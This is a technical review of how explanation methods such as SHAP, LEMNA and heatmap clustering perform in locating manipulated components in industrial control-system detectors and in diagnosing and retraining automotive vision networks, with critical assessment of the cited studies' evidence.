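The switch's share is consistent with the definition of a Shapley value, which measures average effects, not what guarantees one decision. An alarm is more likely on average when the switch is off. The share also depends on the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. If the switch is off in 99% of the recordings and nothing else changes, its share falls to about 0.003, while each indicator's is about −0.125. A small share therefore doesn't prove that an input cannot affect a decision. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) reports that, in an earthquake-hazard model, the input behind a violation of a physical rule could rank last of four by SHAP.

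Günther and colleagues ask whether a local explanation rules out enough possible models to be useful. They compare all models of a given type that produce the observed output with those that also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less flexible, measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because its values at one input depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one reading with that input. A deep enough tree can behave in any way elsewhere. A gradient is also uninformative for an arbitrary smooth function, which can change direction just beyond the point of interest. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited. Gradients become informative if the function's slope and curvature have known limits, or if its slope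 is limited and local stability is guaranteed. A counterfactual is informative for a much wider range of models if it comes with a guarantee that no closer one exists.

These conditions help only partly with a real plant. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth 5 is equivalent to one tree of depth at most 2,500, so its depth is limited, but the theorem does not quantify how much an explanation reveals. It also assumes that every combination of readings can occur. In one of the counterexamples by Günther and colleagues, two inputs always have the same value, as two thermometers on one bearing should, but SHAP also depends on the model's outputs for unequal readings.

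| Result | Main assumptions | Typical sensor model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions cannot reliably show direction or sensitivity | Continuous readings near the explained input, reference data further away, a model type that can take many piecewise linear shapes | Usually holds for temperatures and pressures in a neural network. Two-state valves do not fit, and tree ensembles may not, although models A and B could also be built from small steps |
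| Irrelevant inputs can have the largest Shapley values | Yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely | Rarely holds exactly, because many readings are continuous and some combinations are far more common |
| Local explanations of very flexible models are not informative | The reader knows only the type of model, the output and the explanation | Holds for someone who receives a finished report, but not for engineers who can run the model |
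| SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth | Known depth limit, every combination of readings possible | The limit is usually known, but linked sensors make many combinations impossible |

The theorems therefore restrict an outside assessor more than they restrict the engineers who built the model. A model's builder can also make explanations misleading, so an assessor needs to be able to check them independently, including by running the model on inputs they choose.

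## Testing explanations against known faults in industrial plants

Engineers can test an explanation more directly in an industrial plant. If they deliberately falsify one sensor's readings, they know which component caused the alarm and can check whether the explanation identifies it. Fung and colleagues did this with real attacks on two water testbeds and simulated attacks on a chemical process.

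An explanation needs more than fidelity to pass this test, because it can describe the detector correctly and still identify the wrong component. Suppose a tank's level sensor gives a false reading, the controller reacts by running a pump, and the detector raises an alarm mainly because of the unusual flow. An attribution that ranks the flow first is faithful to the model but directs the operator to the wrong component. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses such a case from the SWaT testbed, in which a compromised level sensor caused a tank overflow.

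### From an alarm to a ranking

Attack data are rare, so the detectors learn from recordings of normal operation. At each time step, a neural network reads the plant's previous 50 states and predicts the next value of every sensor and actuator. The detector then computes

total error = average over all components j of (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where xⱼ is the observed value and x̂ⱼ the prediction. It raises an alarm when the total error exceeds a threshold that only 0.05% of normal validation data exceed.

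The simplest way to find the faulty component is to rank the components by their prediction errors, which requires no explanation tool. Attribution methods try to identify the past readings that led to the error. A saliency map, for example, multiplies each input by the gradient of the total error. SHAP, LIME and LEMNA (a related method designed for security software) explain only the prediction for the component with the largest error, which may be affected by the fault without being its source.

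The study used five detectors. Three were neural networks: a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in time, and two recurrent networks, GRU and LSTM, which carry information from one time step to the next. The other two, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that model each signal separately. The eight attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps and three variants of them (including integrated gradients), and a counterfactual method that replaces one component's readings with normal ones.

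| Source | Attacks | Manipulations of single components | Detected by the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment testbed | 32 | 43 | 33 |
| WADI, water distribution testbed | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Tennessee Eastman, simulated chemical process | – | 89 | 55 |
| Total | 47 real | 156 | 103 |

In the simulation, the rest of the plant responded to each manipulation as a real process would. Eleven of the 100 runs ended in a shutdown and were left out of the test set, so it lacks faults severe enough to stop the plant.

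Fung and colleagues score a method's rankings by dividing the manipulated component's position by the number of components and averaging the result over all manipulations. Lower values of this score, called AvgRank, are better, and a random ranking scores about 0.5. Suppose a plant has 50 components and a method ranks the manipulated components of three faults 1st, 5th and 24th. Its AvgRank is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.48)/3 = 0.20. A method that always ranks the manipulated component 10th also scores 0.20, but an operator who checks the top five components for each fault would find two of the three manipulated components with the first method and none with the second. It is therefore worth also reporting how often the manipulated component ranks near the top.

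### Results at the moment of the alarm

Ranking components by raw error did much worse on the larger set of attacks than in earlier studies. Kravchik and Shabtai found the attacked component among the few largest errors in eight of ten SWaT attacks, and Hwang and Lee succeeded on both attacks they tried.

| Detector | Manipulations detected, of 156 | Culprit ranked first | Culprit in top ten | AvgRank |
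|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

These percentages cover only the manipulations that were detected. The convolutional network ranked the manipulated component in the top ten 70 times, which is 68% of the 103 detected manipulations but only 45% of all 156. AR and PASAD probably did worst because they don't model the links between components, so every component that responds to the fault appears anomalous.

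A good detection score does not guarantee a good ranking. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists detectors with F1 scores above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so a detector can score well without locating the source of any anomaly.

The attribution methods did even worse than raw error. For the convolutional network, SHAP had an AvgRank of 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and saliency maps 0.257, compared with 0.187 for raw error (lower is better). Raw error also did best for the other two networks.

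The same three methods had done well in an artificial benchmark, in which Fung and colleagues altered one component's past readings in an otherwise perfectly predicted window, so that nothing else caused an error. For the convolutional network on SWaT, the altered component had an average rank of 2.6 with saliency maps and SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with raw error. The benchmark is somewhat unfair to raw error, because it leaves the component's current reading unchanged, whereas a real manipulation usually changes that too. But it shows that the methods can find an isolated change, so their poor results on the attacks need another explanation.

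### Why timing matters

Timing is a large part of that explanation. The 50-step window contains mostly normal data if an alarm comes soon after a manipulation starts, while other components have already reacted if it comes late. In one attack on a chemical sensor at SWaT, the sensor's prediction error was too small to trigger an alarm, and the GRU detector raised one only after more than 100 seconds, when many other readings had drifted. The table gives AvgRank for the convolutional network by the delay between the start of the manipulation and the alarm.

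| Delay in time steps | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

The attribution methods beat raw error only in the middle row, which covers ten of the 103 manipulations. Half of the alarms came early, which makes the explanation worse even though early warning is good for the plant.

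Fung and colleagues then recomputed the attributions on a window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the convolutional network, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM, making it the best method for all three. The AvgRank for raw error hardly improved, and it became slightly worse for the GRU and LSTM.

During a real incident nobody knows the start time, so this result is a best case. Operators may still get part of the gain in practice. Without the alarms from the first 50 steps, LEMNA scored 0.101 for the convolutional network at the time of the alarm. That figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from a different set of manipulations, but it suggests that operators should recompute an early explanation after a short wait.

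Engineers investigating a past incident can often work out when it began and choose the window accordingly. They may not need an alarm, because LEMNA scored 0.106 with the well-timed window on manipulations that the convolutional network had missed, about the same as on detected ones. Raw error worsened to 0.334 on the missed manipulations.

### Valves, pumps and gradual changes

The type of component also mattered. These AvgRank values are for the convolutional network with the well-timed window.

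| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous settings | Actuators with a few fixed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

A score of 0.291 means that an on-off valve ranks about 15th among SWaT's 51 components. Fung and colleagues suspect that the methods fail here because they treat "open" and "closed" as points on a continuous scale. Differences between the plants may also explain part of the gap between actuator types, because on-off valves are typical of the water testbeds, while valves in the simulated chemical process take continuous positions.

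Larger manipulations were easier to attribute with every method, but gradual ones were much harder. In five simulated cases, the convolutional network took an average of 200 seconds to detect a sudden change and 1,232 seconds to detect a gradual change to the same value. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 for the sudden changes to 0.551 for the gradual ones, which is no better than chance. Five cases are very few, but ageing sensors also drift gradually, so a trial with only sudden changes will probably make the explanation look more accurate than it is.

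### Combining methods

Raw error works best for sensors and immediately after an attack starts, and attribution methods for continuous actuators and somewhat later. Fung and colleagues therefore combined three normalised scores:

sensor: raw error + saliency map + LEMNA

actuator: raw error + β × (saliency map + LEMNA).

Suppose a sensor has scores of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20, and a valve has scores of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.20. With β = 1, the sensor's total is 0.90 and the valve's is 0.55. With β = 2.5, the valve's total rises to about 1.23, and the valve ranks above the sensor.

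The combination outperformed each single method at most time steps, including at realistic alarm times. It did best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Fung and colleagues found these settings using the same attacks on which they measured the improvement, so a new plant may gain less. But the plain average (β = 1) also beat the individual methods, so tuning cannot account for the whole gain.

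### What operators make of an imperfect list

The team also asked seven practitioners to rate hypothetical lists of suspects from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten components that omitted the culprit in 5% of attacks averaged 4.29. The rating fell to 2.86 at an error rate of 20%, which is roughly what the best combination achieved on SWaT with the LSTM, and to 1.57 at 40%. A list of all 34 components in the example, which can never omit the culprit, averaged 2.43.

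Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and found that practitioners often struggle to diagnose alarms. Some complained of false alarms and of alerts without enough context to trace the cause. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology hindered the adoption of AI tools, and the paper recommends interactive pilot projects to build trust. A trial with known faults could serve as one, because operators would see the tool fail as well as succeed.

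### Is the factorization-machine comparison fair?

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that SHAP, LIME and LEMNA overlook interactions between components. Their method works like LIME but uses a surrogate that includes interactions, called a factorization machine:

g(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ,

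where the second sum runs over all pairs of inputs. Each input i has its own weight wᵢ and a list vᵢ of ten numbers, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ gives the strength of the interaction between i and j. With 51 inputs, the surrogate learns 510 such numbers instead of 1,275 separate pair weights. An input's final score combines its own weight with its interactions.

The paper claims an average improvement of about 20% over SHAP and LEMNA for attacks on several components at once. The table gives the paper's AvgRank results, using the version of the new method that puts more weight on interactions.

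| Method | SWaT, all attacks | SWaT, several components | WADI, one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.338 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.117 |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.366 |

The claim matches the middle column, where the new method's AvgRank is 18% lower than SHAP's and 23% lower than LEMNA's, but only 9% lower than LIME's. Over all SWaT attacks, however, its AvgRank is 16% higher than SHAP's. An operator does not know in advance how many components a fault involves, so the first column is more relevant for choosing a general method.

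The comparison is fair in some respects, since every method explained the same LSTM detector over the same 50 time steps after each alarm. But the middle column is based on eight attacks and reports no margin of error. The detector noticed only one such attack on WADI, and Avdalović and colleagues excluded it. They also count WADI's attacks as 15 in one place and 24 in another. The 2024 study has 24 manipulations, so it is not entirely clear whether the percentages refer to attacks or manipulations.

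A bigger problem is that the comparison omits raw error and the combined ranking. In the 2024 study, raw error beat both SHAP and LEMNA at alarm time, and the combined ranking beat raw error. The results also don't show that interactions caused the gain. Raising their weight from 0.5 to 0.7 left the score for attacks on several components almost unchanged, and there is no result for a version without interactions. The new method may well help when several components fail together, but this evidence doesn't justify replacing the combined ranking with it.

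### Other recent methods

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups readings by time step, component or process stage before computing Shapley values. It reports that this locates SWaT attacks more precisely than SHAP and takes less computation. Accuracy isn't directly comparable across groupings, though, because a random guess has a one in six chance of picking the right SWaT stage but only a one in 51 chance of picking the right component.

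*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a form of conditional replacement. It takes a component's replacement readings from normal windows in which the other components behaved similarly, and it reports better results on SWaT with several detectors. The method seems likely to have two weaknesses. It replaces one component at a time, so it can underrate sensors that back each other up. Once a fault has spread, the other readings are abnormal too, so even the most similar normal windows may be a poor match.

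Mishra and colleagues also measure how quickly and how steadily an explanation finds the culprit:

E = 1 − (delay until a culprit first enters the top k) / (duration of the anomaly)

A = share of the anomaly during which a culprit is in the top k.

The score combines how early the culprit enters the top three (E) with the share of the anomaly it spends there (A). Its basic form is 2EA/(E + A). If a culprit enters the top three 60 seconds into a 600-second anomaly and is there for 300 seconds in total, E is 0.9, A is 0.5 and the score is 0.64. An operator watching a changing list needs both, since a name that appears briefly is easy to miss.

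### Running a trial on one's own plant

The studies suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose faults from the hazard analysis. Cover every type of component, small and large changes, sudden and gradual ones, and some combinations. Decide beforehand which answers count as correct.
2. Produce the faults in a simulator or on an isolated test rig. Editing one sensor's values in an old recording is not enough, because the other readings will not react.
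3. Use some of the faults to choose the threshold, the delay and any weights. Then fix these settings and test on different faults.
4. For each fault, record the component, the start time and the time of the alarm. Rank the components at the alarm, at fixed delays after it and on a window that begins with the fault.
5. Rank them by raw error as well. An attribution method that cannot beat raw error is not worth its cost for this purpose.
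6. Report separately for each type of fault how often the culprit is on a list as long as operators would actually check. Count undetected faults as failures.
7. Include false alarms, and give the lists to operators who do not know which fault, if any, is present.

Avdalović and colleagues removed false alarms from their evaluation, which makes sense for comparing methods. In the control room, however, false alarms also come with a list of suspected causes, and operators may spend hours checking healthy equipment.

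Comparing the rankings on different windows helps to locate a problem. If the ranking is good on the window that begins with the fault but poor at the alarm, a different delay may help. If it is poor on both, engineers can repeat the artificial benchmark to see whether the method finds an isolated change. A method that doesn't is unsuitable for this detector. If it does, the poor rankings are probably due to the way the fault spreads through the plant.

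A few successful trials can't rule out that an explanation tool often misses the cause of a fault. If the tool lists the cause in all of 20 independent trials with stuck valves, it could still miss the cause in up to 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence. With eight successes in eight trials, the limit is 31%.

### Faults that nobody injected

These limits apply only to faults like the ones in the trial. Engineers can't estimate the failure rate for leaks from tests on twenty stuck valves, however many more valve trials they run. They also can't test every combination of faults, since 51 components form 1,275 pairs before the size or timing of the faults is varied.

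For some faults, the explanation tool's ranking doesn't include the real cause. If a pipe leaks where there is no sensor, the tool still ranks some component first, without indicating that the real cause is missing. Engineers can include a few such faults in the tests to find out whether operators notice, but only ones they have thought of.

Manipulations are also imperfect substitutes for natural faults. The University of Glasgow's *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* notes that a system fault can have the same observable effects as an attack, which supports substituting one for the other. But the attacks in these data sets falsify particular readings or commands, whereas a worn pump may change the flow, motor current and temperature together while every sensor reports correctly. A method that is good at finding a single false reading may do badly on such a fault, and only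 trials with worn pumps would show this. Maintenance records can supply some of these cases if staff have established the cause and the plant has kept the sensor data from before the failure.

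## Using explanations to find and correct a model's weaknesses

Engineers can explain the outputs a model got wrong, look for something these errors share, and change the training data or the model's design accordingly. After doing this with their fault detector, Jutte and Odyurt gave it longer stretches of signal. A group at the University of Luxembourg developed a method that clusters the images a vision network gets wrong and uses the clusters to choose new training images. Accuracy rose in both cases, but it is harder to tell how much of the increase came from the explanations.

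### From misclassified windows to a longer input

Jutte and Odyurt trained a network to detect faults in a small computer from windows of 100 consecutive measurements of its electric current, recorded while the computer repeatedly analysed images. The network classified 83.78% of the test windows correctly.

Shapley values for five signal components showed that the network relied mostly on the levels, followed by the high frequencies and the peaks. Within individual recordings, the score for the levels dropped where the network misclassified a window.

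Part of this pattern is automatic, because Jutte and Odyurt explained the network's score for the true class, and Shapley values add up to the difference between that score and its average. Suppose the average is 0.35. The contributions then add up to 0.60 for a correctly classified window that scores 0.95, and to −0.10 for a misclassified window that scores 0.25. At least one component therefore has to contribute less when the network is wrong. It was useful to find that the drop appeared in the levels, because this gave the researchers a specific part of the signal to examine.

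Jutte and Odyurt found that in most errors, the network confused a normal computer with one lacking a fan, and that the two conditions overlap in level. In the training data, normal operation was more common at levels from 0.680 to 0.685, and a missing fan was more common from 0.685 to 0.700. A short window often contains only one level, and one level in this range is not enough to distinguish the two conditions. They expected a longer window to help because it would more often include several levels, and they trained two more networks to test this.

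| Window length | Accuracy | Windows misclassified | Standard deviation reported for the levels score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 83.78% | 16.2% | 0.178 |
| 200 points | 87.9% | 12.1% | 0.170 |
| 400 points | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.155 |

The longest window cut the errors by more than half. The levels also received higher and steadier contribution scores, as expected under the hypothesis. But a more accurate network usually gives the true class a higher score, and the contributions must add up to that score, so their increase is again partly a result of the better accuracy alone.

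### What the longer window proves

The test data came from two machine cycles in each of three scenarios, apparently six cycles in all. Each 100-point window starts 10 points after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their data. The number of independent cases is therefore much closer to six than to the number of windows. If all six cycles contributed equally, going from half right to entirely right on one of them would raise accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, almost the whole gain of 8.5. All the recordings came from one experimental platform, so the result does not show how the network would perform on another computer.

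The same test data was used to find the weakness and to measure the improvement. A pattern found only in those cycles could therefore have led to the choice of the longer window and then made it score better.

Even if the gain is real, it may have another cause. A 400-point window also contains more fluctuations and peaks, and averaging over more data reduces noise. Engineers could check this by averaging the original network's outputs over several short windows that together cover the same 400 points. If this also gave about 92%, they could explain the gain without the hypothesis about levels. They could also compare the improvement on long windows with one level to that on long windows with several. If the hypothesis is right, the improvement should be larger on those with several.

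The study also does not show that engineers needed Shapley values to find the correction. Window length is an obvious setting to vary, and anyone who tried 100, 200 and 400 points would have found the same improvement in three training runs. Jutte and Odyurt argue that explanations are better than such a search because they supply a reason for the adjustment, but they leave the comparison with automated tuning to future work. A fair comparison would allow both approaches the same number of training runs and test the resulting networks on new cycles. Explanations would be worth using if they helped engineers find a good setting in fewer runs, which is most likely when training is slow or there are many settings to choose from.

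An explanation can also help engineers avoid a bad change. Jutte and Odyurt suggest that component scores might justify a simpler network or a lower sampling rate. In their data, high frequencies ranked second among the components, so a lower sampling rate could remove information that the network uses.

The longer window can delay fault detection, which accuracy does not measure. At the same sampling rate, 400 points take four times as long to record as 100, so after a fan fails, the window takes four times as long to fill entirely with data from the fault. The network may recognise the fault before then, but engineers have to measure the detection delay and compare it with the time available to respond.

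### When two methods point to different corrections

Different explanation methods may give engineers different ideas of what to correct, as the scores behind Gravanis and colleagues' chemical-plant comparison show. Their network identified both faults in the table with 99% accuracy. The scores appear to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all 53 variables, so a score near 0 is unremarkable.

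| Variable | Cooling-water fault, integrated gradients | Cooling-water fault, SHAP | Feed-composition fault, integrated gradients | Feed-composition fault, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling-water flow | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling-water temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
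| Separator cooling-water temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Stripper temperature | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.27 | −3.19 |

The methods would lead an engineer to the same place for the cooling-water fault but to different places for the feed-composition fault. The methods also differed on three of the other 18 faults.

Gravanis and colleagues thought SHAP might be more informative because the variables it ranked highest had deviated more from normal operation. This is a reasonable argument about the plant, but it does not show which variables the network used. The tests with random weights showed that an unusual reading can rank high regardless of what the network has learned.

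The stripper temperature has a SHAP score of −3.19, the second largest in the column by magnitude, and it apparently counted against the correct answer. A larger deviation in this variable might make the network miss the fault, so it also deserves attention, even though a list of the most positive scores would omit it.

Engineers can settle the disagreement by replacing the top-ranked readings with normal ones, in this case first those from the compressor and separator, then the two from the cooling system. They should run this test before they collect data or redesign anything. Gravanis and colleagues did not modify their network, so their study offers no evidence about which method leads to better corrections.

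### How HUDD groups a vision network's errors

Vision networks can fail on thousands of test images, too many for engineers to study one heatmap at a time. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) introduced HUDD, a method to reduce this work. They collaborated with IEE, a supplier of car sensing systems. The method assumes that images with similar heatmaps fail for the same reason.

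1. For every test image that the network got wrong, compute a heatmap for each layer with layer-wise relevance propagation. These heatmaps contain the relevance of the layer's neurons, not just of the image's pixels.
2. Rescale the values in each layer to between 0 and 1. Then calculate the distance between every two images a and b as d(a, b) = √Σ(Hₐ − H_b)², where H stands for the heatmap values and the sum runs over all of them.
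3. Merge the most similar images into clusters, then merge similar clusters. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
4. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. Have an engineer look at about five images from each cluster and name what they share.
6. Collect a pool of new images, select those most similar to the failing ones, and label them.
7. Duplicate images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Add them to the original training data and continue training the network.

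To compare layers in step 4, HUDD calculates

looseness = (1/K) × Σ (nⱼ/n) × Dⱼ,

where K is the number of clusters, nⱼ/n is the share of the images in cluster j, and Dⱼ is the average distance between two images in that cluster. If one cluster holds 80% of the images with an average distance of 2 and another holds 20% with an average distance of 5, the looseness is (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5)/2 = 1.3.

This measure may favour small layers, because distances tend to grow with the number of values. In AlexNet, the design behind most of the tested networks, the eighth layer's heatmap has 43,264 values and the tenth layer's has 4,096. If two heatmaps differ by 0.01 in every value, their distance is 2.08 in the eighth layer but 0.64 in the tenth. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values.

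In step 6, HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster with the most similar failing image. It limits the number of images for cluster i to

0.3 × (size of the test set) × (error rate) × (cluster i's share of all failures).

One network, which recognises head positions, failed on 55.93% of 2,825 test images, or about 1,580. Multiplying this by a factor of 0.3 gives a limit of about 474 images for all clusters together, and a cluster with a tenth of the failures gets about 47. The factor reflects how many images the team has the resources to label.

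The engineer's description in step 5 is meant to help engineers decide whether retraining is the right remedy. The retraining itself would produce the same network even if nobody had looked at the clusters. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | Example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline case | The driver's gaze is close to the boundary between two labels | Retrain with more such images, or add a camera at another angle |
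| Gap in the training data | The face is turned left while the eyes look right | Retrain with more such images |
| Missing output class | The eyes are closed, or look at the middle of the scene | Add a class |
| Limitation of the simulator | The face is in an unlikely position | Improve the simulator |

Labelling more images of closed eyes would not help a network that can only answer with one of eight gaze directions.

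### Results on six automotive networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images, while the glasses and traffic-sign networks used photographs. The comparison column gives the better result from two alternatives that required the same amount of labelling. In one, they labelled random images from the pool and retrained the network on those it got wrong. In the other, they followed HUDD's procedure but chose the images at random.

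| Task | Failing images | Clusters | Original accuracy | After HUDD | After the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
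| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

With HUDD, an engineer who inspects five images per cluster would look at only 1.5% to 23% of the failing images. The clustering took between 40 minutes and 14 hours.

The accuracy gains are impressive, but most came from adding data. HUDD's advantage over the better alternative was between 0.30 and 2.08 percentage points. For head position, facial landmarks, traffic signs and glasses, that alternative achieved at least 94% of HUDD's improvement. The advantage was fairly consistent over ten repetitions, although on some tasks a network retrained with HUDD had only about a 60% chance of beating one retrained with an alternative.

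Even this small advantage may be overstated, because HUDD selects new images that resemble failures in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues evaluated the retrained networks on that same test set. The alternative methods did not select images for their resemblance to these failures. Finding out how much of the advantage remains would require a new test set.

Clustering can miss a cause of failure that all the failing images share, as it did with the head-position network. The network's training images showed six simulated faces and its test images a seventh. It was right on 94.45% of the training images but only 44.07% of the test images, and Fahmy and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the new face. Because all the failing images show this face, it cannot distinguish one cluster from another, and an engineer who read only the clusters would have learned about difficult head angles but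 missed the shortage of faces. The pool for retraining contained two additional faces, which probably explains why both alternatives also raised accuracy by more than 22 points.

To check whether the clusters represented plausible causes, Fahmy and colleagues used the settings recorded by the simulator, such as the gaze angle. Beforehand, they listed values of these settings that were likely to cause errors. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failing images, and if its average in the cluster was close to a listed value. Of 46 clusters from three networks, 36 passed.

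The check for closeness was lenient. The boundaries between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average passed if it was within 11.25 degrees of a boundary, as half of all possible angles are. The check also compared failing images only with one another. If dim light is as common in correctly classified images as in a cluster of failures, it is unlikely to explain the failures by itself. An engineer should therefore also count how often a shared feature occurs in correctly classified images before naming it as the cause.

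### Do heatmaps beat simpler features?

SAFE, a follow-up method described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), clusters failing images without using heatmaps. It passes each image through a separate network trained on general photographs and groups the images by that network's internal values, or features. SAFE needs less time and memory than HUDD and does not require access to the failing network's weights.

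SAFE groups failing images by how they look, not by how the network processed them, so two networks that fail on the same images get the same clusters. As an explanation of the network, SAFE would therefore fail the test with random weights, but it can still help engineers find a cause that is visible in the images.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 combinations of features, compression and clustering on six automotive networks. They added causes of error, such as blur, darkness, noise or a mask over the mouth, to images that the networks had classified correctly. They then measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause, and coverage, the share of causes that are present in at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster.

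Features from general photo networks had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for heatmaps and autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct images). Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps work poorly for causes that affect every pixel, such as blur. Two blurred images can have quite different heatmaps if the network relied on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other.

This comparison mixes many ways of compressing and clustering the features, so the next table isolates the effect of the features themselves. It covers the gaze, eye and head-position networks. Both columns use UMAP, which compresses the features to two numbers per image, and DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of images. VGG16 is one of the general photo networks. For existing errors, a cause only needs to be the most common one in some cluster to count as covered.

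| Test | Measure | HUDD heatmaps | VGG16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted causes, equally common | Purity | 99% | 100% |
| | Coverage | 96% | 100% |
| Planted causes, varying in frequency | Purity | 85% | 97% |
| | Coverage | 68% | 93% |
| Errors the networks already made | Purity | 92% | 87% |
| | Coverage | 91% | 100% |

Heatmaps have no general advantage over VGG16 features. They gave purer clusters for existing errors, such as a gaze close to a boundary, but VGG16 features missed fewer causes in every test. In a safety analysis, missing a cause is usually worse than having to sort through a mixed cluster, so the simpler VGG16 features are the better default. Small differences mean little, because the paper's purity figures for the same combination vary somewhat between tables.

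The compression method can matter far more than the features. When the planted causes were equally common, HUDD's heatmaps had 99% purity and 96% coverage with UMAP, but 55% purity and 25% coverage with principal component analysis. None of the 99 combinations exactly reproduces the original HUDD, because Attaoui and colleagues dropped its clustering algorithm after a preliminary test.

No combination did well on causes responsible for less than 5% of a network's failing images. With VGG16, UMAP and DBSCAN, coverage was 100% for causes responsible for more than 18% of the failing images and 85% for rarer ones. Finding more causes also meant inspecting more clusters. The VGG16, UMAP and DBSCAN combination found 28 of 29 planted causes but produced 174 clusters, about six for each cause. A combination with a simpler clustering algorithm produced 19 clusters but found only 17 causes.

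### Turning a cluster into a testable description

The engineer's description of a cluster, such as "head turned and poor light", is too vague to test. SEDE replaces it with limits on the settings of a simulator. According to *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), the method starts with clusters of real images on which the network failed. For each cluster, it searches for simulator settings that produce a varied set of similar images, including some that the network gets right. It then derives an expression that describes the failures. An invented example is

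head angle > 205° and light intensity < 0.3.

The correctly classified images are essential because they show where the failures stop. If every generated image had a head angle above 205° and the network failed on all of them, engineers could not tell whether it would also fail at 195°.

Engineers can use an expression like this to generate training images that satisfy it, retrain the network on them, and then test the correction on different images that also satisfy it. They should also test just outside the limits, at 200° or a light intensity of 0.35, because the retrained network may have improved only under the exact conditions in its training images.

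The simulator has to be able to produce the cause of an error. In two of HUDD's clusters for the head-position network, the images showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. In some clusters for the eye network, the images showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no simulator setting controlled. An expression made only of available settings could describe such a cause only indirectly, if at all. Engineers should therefore also test a correction on real images.

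The same principle works for sensor data if the plant has a simulator. Suppose the faults a pump monitor misses all occur at low motor temperatures. Engineers can simulate faults at different starting temperatures and running times to find where detection begins to fail. If the problem is limited to the first four minutes after a start, they can collect new data from that period and restrict the monitor's use during it until they have corrected the monitor.

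### Checking the corrected model

To measure how well a correction works, engineers need data that they did not use to diagnose the weakness, choose new training examples or choose settings. They therefore cannot reuse the original test data if they found the weakness with them. If the model will be used on new machines or people, the new data should also come from different machines or people. The head-position network should be tested on several new faces, because even a thousand more images of the seventh face would not show how well the network works on an eighth.

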